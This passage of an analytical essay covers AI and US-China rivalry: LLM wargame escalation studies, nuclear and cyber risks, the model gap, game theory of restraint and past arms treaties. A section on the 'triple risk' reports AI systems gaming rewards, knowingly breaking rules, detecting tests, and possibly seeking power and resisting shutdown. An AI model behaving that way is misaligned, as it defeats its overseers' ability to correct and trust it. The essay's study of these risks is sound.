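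Even the language a model reasons in can affect its advice. In *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, Touchent (2026) asked nine models to advise a nuclear-armed country facing an opponent that could not retaliate. When the country was already winning, Claude Sonnet 4.6 launched in 40 percent of runs in English and in none in Japanese. Five other models launched in nearly every condition, whatever the language. Touchent had made launching the winning move, so the launch rates are weak evidence about real crises. The difference between languages is harder to dismiss because the situation was the same in both.

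It is less clear whether a model's country of origin matters. *Strategic Coercion Within Alliances* (2026) simulated a crisis over Greenland. All eight models escalated more when the instructions encouraged coercion, and the Chinese models escalated differently from the Western ones. But in Jensen and colleagues' study, the two most escalatory models and the least escalatory one were all Chinese.

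Panda and Reddie (2026), in *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate*, object that games between language models are evidence about the models, but reveal little about how human leaders would behave. They suspect that models escalate partly because they learn from books on nuclear strategy, which discuss threats much more than accepting defeat. A simulation also cannot show whether a frightened president would follow a model's advice or how a model with access to classified information would perform. These experiments don't measure the probability of nuclear war, but they are a good reason for governments not to assume that a model that was cautious in one test will be cautious in the next.

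### Hidden weapons and hidden attacks

Nuclear deterrence depends on being able to strike back after an attack, so states hide some of their weapons on submarines and mobile launchers. AI might find these weapons by searching vast amounts of sonar and satellite data. It might also improve missile defences enough to stop the missiles that survived a first strike. A state that expected to lose its ability to strike back would have a reason to use its weapons early.

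An attacker would have to find nearly all of its rival's nuclear forces, because a single surviving submarine could destroy many cities. If the attacker had a 90 percent chance of finding each of ten submarines, and the chances were independent, it would find all ten only about 35 percent of the time. The chances may not be independent, however, because a method that exposes one submarine could well expose the others.

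So far these are warnings about what AI might do. Rendall and colleagues report the political scientist James Fearon's argument that countermeasures would defeat such methods, even ones designed by a superintelligence. AI might also make nuclear forces harder to destroy in some respects. Rendall and colleagues reply that an unjustified fear of a first strike could still make a state quick to launch its weapons. They are right, so a government can make a crisis more dangerous merely by boasting about what its AI can find.

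AI also makes cyberattacks easier, which is a more immediate problem. AI agents can search for software flaws continuously, and the agents that broke into Hugging Face in 2026 needed no human to direct each step. The *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint study by the British and American government institutes that test AI, found that this Chinese model was significantly worse at cyber tasks than the best recent models. Its developer, Moonshot AI, planned to let anyone download it within two weeks of its release. The research group Epoch AI estimates that since January 2026 the best downloadable models have trailed the best closed ones by four months on average. If hacking ability follows the same pattern, attacks that only a few companies' models can carry out today may be available to almost anyone by next year.

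Cyberattacks can also mislead governments about who would win a war. A state can display a missile to deter its rival, but if it reveals a way into the rival's network, the rival can close that opening. Each side may therefore enter a confrontation with secret access to the other's systems, unaware that its own are compromised, and both may expect to win. But defenders can use the same AI to find and repair flaws before anyone exploits them. It is still unknown whether attackers or defenders gain more overall, and the answer may depend on how quickly old military and civilian systems are repaired.

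### The gap between American and Chinese models

Fear of falling behind depends partly on how far behind a country is. According to Epoch AI, American companies have developed every leading model since 2023, and Chinese models have trailed them by four to 14 months, with an average of seven. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026 and put it about eight months behind. NDTV's *Chinese AI Is Catching Up To The US Faster Than Before* reports that by July the British institute estimated the gap for the best downloadable Chinese models at four to seven months, compared with six to ten months for most of 2025.

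The gap has probably grown again since. In late November Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat* cited an Epoch AI estimate of six to seven months between two recent models. It suggested that the gap could reach nine months because Washington has made it harder for Chinese companies to rent advanced chips abroad, and American companies have made it harder to train a rival model on their own models' output. Six to nine months is a reasonable estimate for the end of 2026, though it covers only released models.

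Other measures seem to show almost no gap. Business Today's *China narrows AI gap with US to near zero, Stanford report shows* quotes Stanford's finding that the gap had "effectively closed", with the top American model only 2.7 percent ahead in March. In October Mint's *DeepSeek narrows AI gap with US rivals to just 3%* reported scores of 81.1 and 83.4 on one set of tests. Yet on the index that Tom's Hardware used a month later, the best Chinese model scored 47 and the best American one 65, a gap of 28 percent. When a test is too easy for the leading models, one that is several months behind can score nearly as well. Estimates of how many months China trails partly avoid this problem, but they also vary with the choice of tests. The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* points out that CAISI's figures showed the gap widening in May while an independent index showed it holding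 steady.

A seven-month lead in AI would not normally let one great power dominate another. It could be worth much more if AI began to speed up its own development. If progress became ten times faster, the same lead would equal nearly six years of progress at the old pace. Rendall and colleagues discuss the possibility of such an "intelligence explosion", in which each generation of AI helps to build a better one. They also report serious doubts, because new ideas still have to get through procurement and production before they change an army, and spies might steal them first.

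States that fear a permanent loss of power have sometimes started preventive wars. Rendall and colleagues think an AI race is unlikely to cause one for now, because leaders may regard superintelligence as science fiction and because attacking a nuclear-armed country's data centres would be extraordinarily dangerous. But they think leaders might take the risk if they saw an intelligence explosion under way in a rival country. They also note that Taiwan, which China claims, makes a large share of the world's advanced chips, so an AI race would add to the danger of a crisis there.

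### The triple risk

Rendall and colleagues combine these concerns into an argument against racing to superintelligence. If artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that performs most mental tasks at least as well as the most competent people, can improve its successors, superintelligence could follow quickly. The first state to have it might dominate all the others. That prospect gives each state a reason to race, but at most one can win. The race could also cause a war by speeding up decisions, obscuring who is stronger and raising fears that the balance of power is shifting.

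Their third risk is that nobody stays in control. Developers train AI partly by rewarding good results, but a system may find unintended ways to earn the reward. Its behaviour in training also does not reveal what goal it has learned. Almost any goal is easier to achieve with more resources and without interference, so a very capable system might seek power and resist being shut down. AI systems already knowingly break rules to earn rewards, and they can often tell when someone is testing them. In a 2023 survey by Katja Grace and colleagues, 40 percent of AI researchers thought there was at least an even chance of power-seeking AI emerging by 2043.

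A race between great powers to develop AI would leave less time for safety research, encourage secrecy, and make it harder for American and Chinese researchers to work together. If several groups could build superintelligence, the least cautious of them might decide the outcome for everyone.

In 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, drew the opposite conclusion from the same danger. He wanted the United States to race because a healthy lead would let it slow down at the critical moment and get safety right. Rendall and colleagues answer that China might attack before the United States built superintelligence, that an American monopoly on it could help a dictator at home, and that the Trump administration has shown little interest in using its lead for safety. Another problem for Aschenbrenner is that, on current estimates, the lead would allow a pause of only six to nine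 months unless China paused too.

An example with invented numbers illustrates what the disagreement depends on. Losing control does 100 points of harm to each country, and a rival's victory does 50. If neither country races, each has an even chance of finishing first, and the chance of losing control is 5 percent. If one races alone, its chance of finishing first rises to 70 percent, but the chance of losing control rises to 15 percent. Its expected harm falls slightly, from 29 points to 28, so racing looks worthwhile. If both race, their chances of finishing first are even again, but the chance of losing control is still 15 percent, so each faces 36 points of expected harm. Yet neither wants to hold back alone, because its expected harm would then be 45 points.

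Now suppose that a rival's victory counts for only 40 points. A country no longer gains by racing alone, because doing so raises its expected harm from 24 to 25. Each country would hold back if it were confident that the other would, but would still race if it thought the other was racing. The outcome therefore depends heavily on how much each government fears the other's victory and what it believes the other is doing.

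Rendall and colleagues emphasize their claim that China does not appear to be racing to superintelligence. They argue that American politicians and technology companies have done most to spread the idea of a race, and that this idea could provoke one. Their evidence is mainly China's public statements and actions, which are a weak guide to a programme that Beijing would have strong reasons to hide. Fearon doubts that anyone can usefully define a superintelligence that humans cannot yet conceive of. His doubt is a reason to be less confident in predictions of catastrophe, but it does not make catastrophe improbable.

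Rendall and colleagues are cautious about international limits on AI, since states may not accept the necessary monitoring and better algorithms may eventually reduce the need for specialised hardware. They have more hope for safety research, which even one country could do and share. The United States did something similar during the Cold War when it shared information with the Soviet Union about electronic locks for nuclear weapons. The comparison is imperfect because a method for making AI follow instructions may also make it a better weapon, whereas a lock does not make a bomb more powerful.

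### Why AI is harder to manage than missiles

Unlike a nuclear missile, an AI model can have both civilian and military uses. The same model that helps a company write software can help an army plan an attack. Fujimoto and Benz note that defence contractors have formed partnerships with leading AI companies to build military tools on their models. This overlap between civilian and military uses worsens the security dilemma, because a rival cannot easily tell whether a new data centre is for business or for war. It also makes restraint less attractive, since a government that limits the most capable models for military reasons gives up their economic benefits too.

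The private companies that build frontier AI models may have interests that differ from their nation's. American private investment in AI reached $285.9 billion in 2025, more than twenty times China's disclosed private total, according to Business Today. Companies that have raised so much money have a strong reason to tell their governments that slowing down would mean losing to a foreign rival. Any promise two presidents make about frontier AI also depends on whether they can make companies keep it.

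AI is also hard to control because models can be copied. A trained model is a set of files, and once a developer publishes them it cannot get them back. Even when a company keeps its files secret, competitors can use the model's answers to train their own. This makes a lasting monopoly less likely, which should ease some fears of permanent domination. But it also means an agreement between the United States and China could fail to restrain a third country or a criminal group that already had a capable model.

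Outsiders also struggle to tell what a model can do. The 1987 missile treaty banned the Soviet SS-20 but allowed the SS-25, which looked the same from outside, so experts built a detector that told them apart by their neutron emissions. Fujimoto and Benz point out that AI has no comparable instrument. Researchers are trying to read a model's abilities and intentions from its internal workings, but their methods do not yet produce evidence that experts would generally accept. External tests can give very different results. Kimi K3 ranked first on a popular coding leaderboard in the same month that the British and American institutes found it well behind at cyber tasks. CAISI judged that DeepSeek V4 Pro was weaker than its developer's report suggested.

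AI may still make other agreements easier to check. It could compare thousands of satellite images of missile bases and alert inspectors to changes that a human analyst would miss. Rendall and colleagues list arms control monitoring among AI's possible benefits for peace. AI would help most with weapons that leave physical traces. If the agreement were about AI itself, each government would first have to decide whether to trust the software doing the checking.

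## When rivals keep to an agreement

No court or police force can make the United States or China keep a promise about AI. As Oye (1985) points out in *Explaining Cooperation Under Anarchy*, this is one consequence of anarchy. Yet rivals keep some agreements for years. A state that nobody can compel may still follow a rule if it would lose more than it gained by breaking it. Game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, helps show when states are in that position.

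### When cheating pays

Suppose two rivals choose in each round whether to hold back their AI programmes or race. If both hold back, each gets 3 points, and if both race, each gets 1. If only one races, it gets 5 and the other gets 0. A state gets more points by racing whatever its rival does: 5 instead of 3 if the rival holds back, and 1 instead of 0 if the rival races. If the two meet only once, both therefore race and get 1 point each, although each would have got 3 if both had held back. Game theorists call this the prisoner's dilemma.

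Repeating the game can change the result. Let d be what a point in the next round is worth to a state now, such as 0.9 points. Suppose each state holds back until the other cheats, and then races in every later round. Keeping the agreement brings 3 points in every round, which is worth 3/(1 − d) in total. Cheating brings 5 points once and 1 point in every later round, which is worth 5 + d/(1 − d). Keeping the agreement is at least as good as cheating when d is at least (5 − 3)/(5 − 1) = 0.5.

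This assumes that the rival responds in the next round. If a state can cheat undetected for k rounds, earning 5 points in each, the condition becomes d^k ≥ 0.5. With four rounds, d must be at least about 0.84, so a state with a d of 0.9 would still comply.

If there is also a 10 percent chance after each round that the contest ends for good, with nothing to gain afterwards, the effective weight on the next round falls from 0.9 to 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81. The agreement then fails because future punishment is less certain, even though both governments are as patient as before. Catching the cheat one round sooner would allow the agreement to hold, because 0.81 cubed is about 0.53.

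The temptation to cheat depends on how long the other side takes to respond, which can be much longer than it takes to detect the violation. NIPP (2026), an American research institute, argues that Washington is usually reluctant to denounce violations because it wants to protect the arms control process, and that it keeps observing agreements long after its opponents have stopped. If inspectors found a violation after one round and the government spent three more deciding what to do, cheating would be as tempting as if inspectors had taken four rounds to find it and the government had responded at once.

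Punishing a violation for ever is also harsh. *The evolution of cooperation* (Axelrod, 2006; first published in 1984) reports computer tournaments in which programs played the prisoner's dilemma repeatedly. The most robust strategy began by cooperating and then copied its opponent's previous move. This strategy allows cooperation to resume after a violation, but it also weakens the punishment. With the payoffs above, a state could cheat once, accept one round of retaliation and return to the agreement, so d must be at least two-thirds, rather than a half, to deter cheating.

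The calculation simplifies real rivalries by assuming that each state is a single decision-maker, that both have the same known payoffs and that there are no false alarms. It also shows only that restraint can last, not that it will, because two states that expect each other to race will race, however much they care about the future. Its most doubtful assumption for AI is that cheating brings no permanent advantage. A state that used four undetected rounds to build a decisive lead would not go back to 1 point per round when its rival found out.

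### When fear is the problem

In other situations neither state wants to cheat, but each is afraid of being the only one to hold back. The philosopher Jean-Jacques Rousseau described hunters who can catch a stag only by working together, though each can catch a rabbit alone. In an AI version of this stag hunt, joint restraint gives each state 4 points, racing gives 3 whatever the other does, and holding back alone gives 0. A state that is sure its rival will hold back has no reason to race. If a state thinks the chance of its rival holding back is p, then holding back gives it 4p points on average, which is more than the 3 from racing only if p is above 75 percent.

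Fairly small doubts can end restraint. Suppose a government is 80 percent sure that its rival is holding back, and then discovers an unexplained data centre, which the rival may have built for weather forecasting. If such a discovery is twice as likely when the rival is racing as when it is holding back, the government's confidence should fall to about 67 percent, and it will race too.

In the stag hunt, therefore, states need to reassure each other, for example by giving advance notice of large projects or making a visible sacrifice that a state planning to race would not make. Threats add little, since neither side wants to cheat. In the prisoner's dilemma, reassurance is not enough, because a state that is certain of its rival's restraint can gain 5 points by exploiting it. Such a state will keep to the agreement only if it expects its rival to catch and punish cheating. Inspection helps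 in both games, because it deters cheating in the prisoner's dilemma and reassures both sides in the stag hunt.

Babic and Wong (2026), in *Countries must move beyond seeing AI as a race*, think that AI is closer to a stag hunt. They point out that one country's use of a model does not stop another from using it, since anyone can run DeepSeek's open models. The prizes they have in mind are commercial gains and avoiding shared disasters, such as a crisis that escalates because each side overestimates the threat from the other. They are right about those prizes, but their argument works less well for military power, because only one country can be ahead even if both use the same model.

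Whether two countries face a prisoner's dilemma or a stag hunt can depend on how much their leaders fear a rival's victory. In the earlier example, where racing raises the risk of losing control of AI, they face a prisoner's dilemma if leaders count a rival's victory as a loss of 50 points and a stag hunt if they count it as a loss of 40. Even in the stag hunt, each country would need to be more than 85 percent sure that the other would hold back before doing so itself.

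AI policy probably includes both stag hunts and prisoner's dilemmas. Warning each other about accidents and keeping dangerous models away from criminals look like stag hunts, because neither Washington nor Beijing gains much by failing to cooperate. A limit on the best military models looks much more like a prisoner's dilemma. Governments may also disagree about which game they are in, and a government that offers reassurance without verification takes a serious risk if its rival sees a chance to win.

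### What institutions can supply

Realists expect states to compete for power because nobody else will protect them. In *After Hegemony*, Keohane accepted that states are selfish but argued that they would still find it worthwhile to build institutions. Institutionalists, who developed this view, think rules can change states' calculations in several ways.

Regular meetings and a series of agreements give a state more future benefits to lose if it cheats. Reporting and inspection let its rival respond sooner. Standing rules save governments from negotiating every deal from the beginning.

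An institution can also link one subject to another, so that a state caught cheating on AI loses something in trade as well. If the state loses 1 more point in every round of punishment, leaving it with 0, the condition for cheating that goes undetected for four rounds becomes d^4 ≥ 0.4. This requires a d of about 0.80, so the agreement that failed at 0.81 would now hold.

Keohane and Martin (1995), in *The Promise of Institutionalist Theory*, add that rivals may want an agreement but fail to settle on its terms. For example, two governments could limit chips, training runs or military uses of AI, and each option would suit one of them better. An institution can make one option the obvious choice, which game theorists call a focal point. Keohane and Martin therefore think institutions may matter more when states quarrel over who gains most.

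### Do institutions only reflect power?

In *The False Promise of International Institutions*, Mearsheimer (1994) concluded that institutions have "minimal influence on state behavior". He argues that the strongest states write the rules to keep or increase their power, and that the rules last only as long as the balance of power behind them. He grants that NATO helped prevent a third world war, but he thinks the balance between the United States and the Soviet Union kept the peace in Europe, and that NATO was mainly the tool Washington used to manage its side of that balance.

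Keohane and Martin reply that, given the same power and interests, states behave differently when an institution exists. Nobody, they say, claims that institutions work without power. They also point out that in 1990 Mearsheimer expected NATO might disintegrate without a Soviet threat and thought the European Community would probably weaken. By 1995 neither was in decline. They ask why governments would commit so much money and prestige to bodies that make no difference. Ruggie (1995) notes that American leaders after the Second World War had institutional aims for the United Nations, NATO and European unification, and pursued them against realist opposition. These are good points against the claim that institutions do nothing, though a government may also pay for an institution because it is a convenient instrument of power.

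Mearsheimer's other main objection is that states care about relative gains, meaning how much they gain compared with a rival. Even if nobody cheats, a rival that gains more from an agreement can turn the difference into military strength. In the prisoner's dilemma, this concern makes agreements harder to sustain. If each state subtracts half of its rival's points from its own, the minimum d rises from 0.5 to about 0.78. If each subtracts all of them, so that only the gap counts, no d below 1 is high enough to sustain the agreement.

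Mearsheimer discusses two arguments that relative gains, meaning which state benefits more from an agreement, sometimes matter less. Robert Powell argued that they matter little when war is too costly to consider. Mearsheimer answers that the superpowers competed intensely over relative gains even though both had huge nuclear arsenals. Duncan Snidal argued that relative gains matter less when there are many powerful states, because a state that falls behind one of them can find allies among the others, but he concedes that the problem is serious between two states. The rivalry over the best AI models is close to a contest between two states, so negotiators will probably have to balance each side's gains as carefully as they check for cheating.

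Some evidence suggests that rules change behaviour. Keohane and Martin cite Ronald Mitchell's finding that treaty rules on tanker equipment sharply reduced deliberate oil discharges at sea. They also cite Martin's study of the 1982 Falklands War, when Britain kept its European partners' sanctions on Argentina in place by making concessions on the European Community's budget. Mearsheimer thinks Britain could have struck such a deal without the Community, but Keohane and Martin point out that outside the Community, Britain got significant support only from Commonwealth countries and the United States.

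Mearsheimer, by contrast, cites studies of trade and telecommunications in which governments worried more about relative gains than about cheating. He also notes that the International Energy Agency, which rich oil-importing countries set up to handle shortages, failed in the 1979 oil crisis.

Most of these cases involve allies or trading partners, who could survive being cheated, whereas a military rival that is cheated may not get a chance to respond. Yet Mearsheimer accepts that the superpowers signed arms control agreements, and explains them as deals that roughly matched the distribution of power and addressed both sides' worries about cheating. Institutionalists would expect a first agreement on AI to meet much the same conditions. They disagree with him about whether the institution could keep the agreement going after the balance of power changed.

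### Promises that will not last

Fearon, in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, asked why states fight when war is wasteful. Suppose two states dispute territory that yields 100 points a year, and a war would permanently destroy a fifth of that yield. If the stronger state has a 60 percent chance of winning, it can expect 48 points a year from fighting, and its rival can expect 32. Any division that gives the stronger state between 48 and 68 points would leave both better off than war.

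Two rival states may fail to reach a deal that both prefer to war because each knows its own strength best and has an incentive to exaggerate it. They may also fail because one of them will later have reason to break the deal, which is known as the commitment problem. Powell (2006) shows in *War as a Commitment Problem* that this happens when power is about to shift by more than the two states save by avoiding war.

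Suppose the stronger state expects its chance of winning to fall from 60 to 30 percent next year and stay there. Its rival could then get 56 points a year by fighting, and so cannot credibly promise to accept less. That leaves the declining state at most 44 points a year from peace, compared with 48 from fighting now. If it cares enough about later years, it will attack, even if its rival offers it all 100 points this year. If its chance of winning fell only to 40 percent, it could expect up to 52 points a year from peace and would have no reason to fight. In this example, the declining state has a reason to attack only if it expects its chance of winning to fall by more than 25 percentage points.

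In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, a state that cares about the future keeps its agreements, but in a model where power shifts quickly, the same concern can make it attack.

Powell finds the same mechanism when striking first brings an advantage, because a state that waits hands that advantage to its rival. It also appears when the disputed thing is a source of power. Small concessions need not lead to war if each changes the balance of power only slightly. The danger comes from a concession that changes it abruptly, such as giving up a mountain pass. Most shipments of AI chips would change the balance only slightly, but one that let a country automate its AI research might change it abruptly.

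*Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* applies Fearon's argument to superintelligence and argues that the risk of pre-emptive war is significant in the period before one state develops it. Nuclear weapons weaken this argument considerably. In Powell's model, if war would destroy half or more of what is at stake, even a shift from certain victory to certain defeat would not make attacking worthwhile. A nuclear war between great powers would destroy far more than half. But a government might hope to stop a rival's programme by sabotage or a limited strike, which it could expect to be much less destructive. The greater danger is probably that such an attack would escalate beyond what its planners intended.

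Understanding a rival better does not necessarily make war less likely. Powell points out that as British leaders became surer of what Hitler wanted, they became more willing to fight. Talks can prevent a war that would result from a mistake, but they cannot make a rival keep a promise it will soon be strong enough to break.

An agreement could reduce the commitment problem by slowing both countries' progress, so that neither expected a sudden shift in power. This would work only if each country could verify that the other was slowing down.

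### When inspection is itself a threat

Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, begin with a puzzle like Fearon's. States spent about 2.2 percent of the world's output on their armed forces in 2016, although rivals could often keep the same balance of power more cheaply by agreeing to arm less. A state could remove its rivals' fear of secret cheating by letting inspectors go wherever they liked, but Coe and Vaynman argue that states refuse because inspectors would also see things that would help an attacker.

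In one model of arms control, one state may arm and the other may monitor it. Monitoring must reveal enough for the monitoring state to catch a violation in time, but not so much that this state would rather use what it learns to attack or to build better weapons of its own. Suppose the deal needs inspections with at least a 70 percent chance of catching a violation, but inspections with more than a 50 percent chance would reveal too many military secrets. No level of inspection is then acceptable to both states, so they go on arming.

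Coe and Vaynman find, however, that if inspection revealed violations and nothing else, a deal would always be possible, no matter how strong the temptation to cheat. With perfect monitoring, the other side would see a violation as it happened and could respond just as it would have without a deal. This result depends on the government responding, which NIPP doubts it would do.

Iraq had suspended its nuclear, chemical and biological weapons programmes by 1996, yet it kept obstructing inspectors. To be sure that the work had stopped, the inspectors needed to search Saddam Hussein's palaces and question the security office that had hidden the programmes. That office also protected Saddam, and the United States was helping Iraqis who wanted to overthrow him. The CIA had placed agents in earlier inspection teams and reportedly used visits to coordinate with people planning a coup. In captured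 recordings, Saddam and his officials discuss the danger that inspections posed to the regime. Senior American officials took his resistance as evidence that he still had weapons.

Coe and Vaynman conclude that without this danger, Iraq would have accepted full inspections and the 2003 war would not have happened. Their conclusion assumes that Washington wanted to disarm Iraq more than it wanted to remove Saddam, which is disputable. Their explanation of why he obstructed the inspectors does not depend on that assumption.

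They find the same pattern elsewhere. Rivals limited battleships, which spies could count in the shipyards, and missile silos, which satellites could photograph. But rivals limited missiles on mobile launchers only after negotiators had designed less revealing inspections. The arms races they study account for almost 40 percent of the world's military spending over two centuries, which shows how important the cases are but not how much of the spending better inspection methods would have prevented.

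AI has several features that make this trade-off severe. Coe and Vaynman expect inspections to be more intrusive when a capability is small, quick to produce or hard to tell from civilian technology. An inspector who had to examine an AI model closely might learn how to copy it.

Some features of AI make an agreement easier to verify. Large data centres are hard to hide, and private companies own many of them. By Coe and Vaynman's reasoning, inspecting a civilian site is less dangerous than inspecting a military base because it exposes fewer military secrets. That advantage will shrink as armed forces run more of their work in commercial data centres.

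A neutral inspector could in principle see everything and report only whether a state was complying. But both sides would have to trust it to report violations and keep their secrets, and the CIA's use of the inspections in Iraq to spy shows why they might not. Better sensors would avoid this problem by letting each side check from a distance. Openness also makes compliance easier to check, but China is much more closed than the United States, so American officials would probably ask for more inspection than Chinese officials would accept.

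### The conditions for an agreement

Taken together, these theories predict that great powers will keep an agreement on AI under five conditions:

- The other side can detect and answer a violation before it pays off.
- A single violation cannot bring a decisive advantage.
- Neither side expects a large and sudden shift in power.
- Both gain about equally, or at least neither gains enough to threaten the other.
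- Checking compliance does not reveal much that would help an attacker.

A channel for warning each other about AI accidents comes close to meeting all five, since cheating would gain little and nobody would need to inspect anything. A limit on very large data centres is harder, because outsiders can see the buildings but not what the chips inside are doing. A limit on algorithms or on software inside military networks looks nearly impossible for now, because one side could hardly check it without entering the systems the other most wants to protect.

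According to New Books Network's *Enemies in Agreement*, a summary of a 2026 book by Vaynman, uncertainty caused by a change of leader or by social unrest can make arms control possible between adversaries. Rapid technical progress is a more serious obstacle to agreement than political turmoil. If a secret project takes two years to produce an advantage, a rival that needs a year to discover it through inspections and respond can still deter it. If AI shortens the project to six months and the rival still needs a year, the rival will respond too late.

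## What past arms agreements show about the conditions for success

Rivals have made arms agreements often enough to compare these predictions with experience. In *Enemies in Agreement*, Vaynman counts about 225 since 1713, only slightly more than the number of wars between states. The table compares nine agreements and one proposal that was never adopted, the Baruch Plan.

| Case | What it covered | Who could check | What each side stood to gain | What became of it |
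|---|---|---|---|---|
| Washington Naval Treaty (1922) | Battleships and aircraft carriers | Each navy, by watching foreign shipyards | Lower costs for all; for Japan, a smaller American fleet | Japan left at the end of 1936 |
| Baruch Plan (1946) | All dangerous atomic work | An international authority | Safety from a Soviet bomb for Washington; a later end to the American one for Moscow | Moscow rejected it |
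| Hotline (1963) | Messages in a crisis | Nobody needed to | A quick way to explain themselves | Still in use |
| Limited Test Ban Treaty (1963) | Nuclear tests above ground and under water | Each side, from a distance | Less fallout, with freedom to test underground | Still in force |
| Incidents at Sea Agreement (1972) | Dangerous manoeuvres | Captains on the spot | Fewer collisions | Still in force |
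| SALT I interim agreement (1972) | Launchers for long-range missiles | Satellites | More launchers for Moscow; more warheads and bombers for Washington | Its five-year term ended in 1977 |
| Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty (1972) | Defences against missiles | Satellites | Confidence that it could still retaliate | The United States left in 2002 |
| Biological Weapons Convention (1972) | Germ weapons | Nobody | Safety from the other's germ weapons | Still in force, but the Soviet Union secretly broke it |
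| INF Treaty (1987) | Ground-launched missiles of intermediate range | Inspectors | Removal of missiles that could strike within minutes | The United States left in 2019 |
| New START (2010) | Deployed long-range nuclear weapons | Inspectors until 2020, then satellites | A predictable rival | Expired in February 2026 |

### Battleships and the atomic bomb

The Washington Naval Treaty stopped an arms race that had already begun. Its text, printed in *Conference on the Limitation of Armament* (1922) in Foreign Relations of the United States, allowed the United States and Britain to replace their battleships up to a total of 525,000 tons each, Japan up to 315,000, and France and Italy up to 175,000 each. The powers had six months to make their surplus ships unfit for war and eighteen to finish disposing of them, mostly by sinking or scrapping them.

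The National WWII Museum's *The Washington Naval Conference of 1921-22* explains why Japan accepted a limit of 60 percent of the American tonnage. Moderates in Tokyo feared the cost of an arms race, and the navy minister, Katō Tomosaburō, saw that a smaller American fleet would threaten Japan less. The United States, Britain and Japan also promised not to build new bases on many of their Pacific islands, which made the ratio better for Japan than it looked. If the United States could have sent only half its battleships so far from home, Japan would have had 315,000 tons against 262,500.

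The treaty limited the size of cruisers but not their number, so the navies competed to build cruisers until a further treaty in 1930 limited those too. Opponents of the limits then became dominant in the Japanese navy. UK Parliament records show that Japan gave notice of withdrawal on 29 December 1934 and left two years later. Japan attacked Pearl Harbor less than five years after leaving.

The naval treaty needed no inspectors, but the same governments never agreed on limits for armies and air forces, which would have required inspections. Coe and Vaynman find that France insisted on inspections to make sure Germany stayed weaker, while Britain resisted them because inspectors would have discovered weaknesses in its own forces.

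In 1946 the American financier Bernard Baruch proposed an international authority that would manage nuclear materials and carry out inspections. According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, Baruch told the United Nations that a country needed "a guarantee of safety" before it gave up winning weapons. The United States would therefore keep its bombs until the controls worked, which meant the Soviet Union would have to admit inspectors and stop its own bomb project while the Americans were still armed. Moscow wanted the Americans to destroy their bombs first, even though they could not yet check Soviet laboratories.

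### Agreements during the Cold War

The agreements of 1963 required much less. During the Arab-Israeli war of 1967, President Lyndon Johnson used the hotline set up under one of them to tell Moscow that American carriers in the Mediterranean were launching aircraft because an American ship had been attacked. Soviet commanders might otherwise have thought the United States was joining the war.

In the test ban talks, American, British and Soviet negotiators first tried to end all nuclear testing. The United States wanted at least seven inspections a year on Soviet soil, and the Soviet Union offered no more than three. In 1963 they settled for banning tests in the air, in space and under water, which each side could detect from a distance. Fallout dropped sharply, but both superpowers carried out more tests underground after the ban than they had in total before it.

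The Incidents at Sea Agreement addressed a danger that American and Soviet officers knew firsthand, because their ships shadowed and sometimes hit each other. The two navies agreed not to aim guns at each other in mock attacks or disrupt each other's formations, and they met regularly to review complaints. The rules did not stop deliberate confrontation. In 1988, two Soviet warships bumped two American ones in waters off Crimea that Moscow claimed.

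SALT I (Strategic Arms Limitation Talks) relied on satellites instead of inspectors to verify compliance. It froze missile launchers at about 2,400 for the Soviet Union and 1,700 for the United States. The United States accepted the lower limit because it had more bombers and was putting several warheads on each missile. Both sides then added thousands of warheads without breaking the agreement, which counted only launchers.

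The ABM Treaty was based on the idea that missile defences could make both sides less safe, partly because a rival would build more missiles to get through them. *The Purposes of Arms Control* (2018) argues that the Nixon administration used the treaty to pursue disarmament, a more stable balance and an advantage over the Soviet Union at the same time.

The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty survived a serious violation. American satellites spotted a prohibited Soviet radar near Krasnoyarsk in 1983, and the Soviet Union admitted the breach in 1989. The George W. Bush administration later withdrew from the treaty because it wanted missile defences against smaller states.

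The Biological Weapons Convention has no formal verification, so it provided no such evidence. The United States had given up its germ weapons in 1969. The Soviet Union joined the convention and secretly expanded its programme, which eventually employed tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people, and Moscow blamed contaminated meat. A senior scientist defected in 1989, and Boris Yeltsin admitted the programme in 1992. Some Soviet officials apparently believed that the Americans were cheating too, so American restraint had done little to reassure them.

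The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty had the strictest inspections of any agreement in the table. It banned ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres, and the Soviet Union destroyed 1,846 of them and the United States 846. According to Vaynman, Reagan's advisers met in Miami in September 1987 and argued about whether the new Soviet leaders meant to cooperate. In Vaynman's view, this doubt probably helped. A government that is 90 percent sure its rival has strong reasons to cheat will not pursue a deal, but if it is only 50 percent sure, a deal with strict inspections may be worth the risk.

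While negotiating the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty, the United States demanded the right to search almost anywhere, but dropped the demand in August 1987 because American agencies and companies did not want Soviet inspectors in their buildings. The United States left the treaty in 2019 after accusing Russia of deploying a forbidden cruise missile. American officials also complained that China, which had never joined, was free to build the missiles the treaty banned.

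### New START and the Shenzhen declaration

New START limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed long-range warheads each, on no more than 700 deployed missiles and bombers. Inspections stopped in 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed. The Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath* recounts how Vladimir Putin suspended Russia's participation in 2023 and demanded that Washington end its support for Ukraine. Russia stopped sharing data, and the United States followed. The State Department still found no large-scale Russian activity above the limits, although it thought Russia might have slightly exceeded the warhead limit in 2024. Both countries roughly kept to the limits for three years after the treaty stopped working normally, because doing so served their interests and they could still monitor each other by satellite.

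In September 2025 Putin offered to observe New START's limits for one more year. Trump called this a "good idea" but never formally replied, according to Liang (2026), in *New START Expires As U.S. Urges 'Modernized' Treaty*. The treaty expired on 5 February 2026. American officials wanted a new treaty to cover Russia's short-range nuclear weapons and address China's growing arsenal. Russia promised to respect the limits for as long as the United States did.

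The Federation of American Scientists estimates that the United States and Russia could each nearly double their deployed nuclear arsenals. The United States could load hundreds of weapons onto bombers within days or weeks, but it would need many months to put 400 to 500 more warheads on submarines. Russia would have time to respond to most of this build-up, but without inspections and shared data, each side is more likely to assume the worst.

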